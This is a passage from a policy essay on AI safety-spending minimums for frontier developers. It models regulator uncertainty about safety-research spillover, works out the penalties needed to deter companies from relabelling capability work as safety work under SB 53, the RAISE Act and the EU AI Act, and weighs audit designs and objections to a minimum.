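The AI Futures Project, by contrast, most wants extra time late in the process, when more capable AI systems could help with the research. Much of this disagreement depends on whether safety methods developed on weaker models still work on stronger ones. Gan's main scenario assumes they do. If they often fail, a spending minimum that falls over time would cut safety research just when companies had to start again.

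### Why spillover matters more than productivity

A regulator would have to set a minimum without knowing how well safety research works. To test how much this ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe, Gan compared two regulators. One chose fixed shares before learning which of 13 possible accounts of how well safety research works was true, and the other knew the answer in advance.

In the ten versions where safety research did not also improve capabilities, the regulator's ignorance worsened the result by at most 0.15 percentage points under the main limit on lost services. In the versions where it did, ignorance worsened the result by up to 5.9 points when customers could use the freed chips. Telling the regulator whether safety research improved capabilities eliminated that effect, but telling it whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it.

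Productivity changes how much good a policy does, but hardly changes which policy is best. If safety research is half as productive as the regulator hoped, the minimum still costs customers the same and delays new models by the same amount, and the alternative policies do less good too. But if there is spillover, meaning that safety research also improves the models, moving compute to it causes less delay and costs customers less, so the regulator could have set a higher minimum.

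This is a good reason for a disclosure rule to cover spillover as well as spending. For example, companies could report how a general capability score changed when they applied a new safety method. But Gan's exercise assumes that the regulator can learn about spillover perfectly and for free, which no real test allows. It also assumes that the company uses its compute exactly as the regulator orders, so it doesn't show how well a minimum would work if companies relabelled other work as safety.

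### When misreporting pays

Suppose a company relabels 25 million GPU-hours of capability research as safety research to meet a minimum. At $2 per GPU-hour, it keeps $50 million of compute for capability work that it should have moved. If it cares only about money, misreporting pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty

If the regulator has a 10 percent chance of both finding the false report and succeeding in imposing the penalty, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the company. At exactly $500 million, the company would neither gain nor lose on average by filing the false report.

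A $50 million gain is plausible for a frontier developer. One percent of Anthropic's estimated compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was about $59 million.

| Rule | Maximum penalty for one violation | Detection needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
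| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue | $600 million | More than 8.3% |
| White House accord | None | Impossible |

The EU figure comes from the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine can also apply when a company gives the European Commission misleading information. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but even those would have been too small in this example. If New York required quarterly reports and treated each false one as a separate violation, the fines for a year of false reports would total at most $10 million.

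A penalty can grow with the gain from misreporting if the law sets it as a multiple of the amount misreported. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the multiple has to exceed ten, whether the company relabelled $5 million of research or $500 million. If better auditing raises the chance of detection to 50 percent, a multiple above two is enough.

The formula leaves out other reasons to be honest. Executives may fear for their reputations, employees may refuse to take part, and investors in a listed company can sue over false statements. These may well deter more misreporting than a $1 million fine. A large penalty for any error would also punish companies for honest disagreements about what counts as safety. A regulator should reserve the multiple for reports that a company knew were false, and require only a correction for other errors.

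### Designing a rule that is harder to game

Unannounced checks probably help most, because they raise the chance of detection, and every other safeguard depends on that. Besides the random sample of jobs described earlier, a regulator could pick one week at random each quarter and name it only after it ended. The company would have to hand over its complete job log for that week and reconcile it with invoices and power readings. Since any week could be chosen, the company would have to keep accurate labels all year.

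A minimum could also apply to both FLOPs and recorded staff time, the pair that is hardest to inflate together. If the minimum were 10 percent of each, a company that devoted 12 percent of its FLOPs and 2 percent of its staff time to safety would fail, unless an auditor confirmed that AI systems were doing most of its safety research.

A sharp threshold gives companies just below it a strong incentive to relabel spending, as the Chinese tax programme showed. Suppose the fictional developer must spend 10 percent of its 55 million research hours on safety and faces a $20 million fine if it falls short. At 9.9 percent, it could avoid the fine by relabelling just 55,000 hours. The regulator could reduce this incentive by instead charging $3 for each missing hour, which is more than the $2 that each hour costs. Relabelling 55,000 hours would then save the company only $165,000.

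A gradual charge still leaves an incentive to relabel, however, because even a company far below the minimum gains from every hour it relabels. British research tax relief has no threshold, and companies still overclaimed. The charge prevents a tiny false entry from being worth millions, but the regulator still has to audit for large ones.

Companies should also publish results next to their spending. For each large project, they could state which harm it addressed, what the researchers found and what the company did about it. A company that had spent a million GPU-hours repeating old tests would have to say so publicly. The regulator should not turn these lists into a score, because companies would then choose projects that were sure to produce impressive results. The lists should include failed experiments, which can be a good use of compute.

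### Objections to a minimum

**A spending minimum rewards waste.** A company below the minimum gains by spending more, whether or not it has anything useful to study. American health insurers responded to their own minimum partly by letting claims rise. One good remedy, from the AI Futures Project's proposal, is to let companies count compute they donate to outside safety nonprofits toward the minimum. A company that has run out of good ideas could then give compute to researchers who have them. Letting companies carry unused hours into the next year would also reduce pointless tests run in December to meet the minimum. Neither measure helps if there are too few good projects anywhere, which is another reason to start with a low minimum.

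**A spending minimum penalises efficient safety work.** If a company gets the same safety results with half the compute, its safety share falls, possibly below the minimum. It also gets no credit for safer choices that use little compute, such as delaying a release. The AI Futures Project accepts that compute shares have this weakness, and gives the example of a company that avoids training methods that could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It argues that limits on assessed risk would reward such choices better.

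This objection is the hardest to answer. A regulator could lower the minimum for a company whose outside assessors judged its risk to be low, but that would bring back pressure on assessors. Requiring disclosure without a minimum avoids the objection, since an efficient company can explain its low figure without facing a penalty.

**It favours large companies.** The amount a percentage minimum requires grows with the company, but the cost of records and audits does not. If records and audits cost $1 million a year, they would take 0.5 percent of the fictional developer's $200 million research budget and 20 percent of a $5 million one. California and New York largely avoid this by placing their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

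For a spending minimum, though, revenue is the wrong test. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before selling anything, and it would fall below a revenue threshold. New York's law used compute to define a large developer until the 2026 amendments replaced it with revenue. A threshold based on annual research compute would cover the new company and still exempt small ones.

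**It exposes secrets.** Competitors would learn little from a company's annual safety share, but they could learn more from frequent or detailed figures. A sudden rise in dangerous-capability tests might show that a new model was nearly ready. Companies could send quarterly figures to the regulator in confidence and publish annual ones a few months late. The Californian and New York laws already let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. An auditor could check the full versions to see whether a company had redacted a trade secret or just an embarrassing number.

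The objection is stronger against the AI Futures Project's proposal, which would require companies to publish the research itself. Some safety research describes how to defeat safeguards, and foreign developers and criminals could read it too. The proposal's exceptions would have to cover such work, and auditors would then have to judge the purpose of the research after all.
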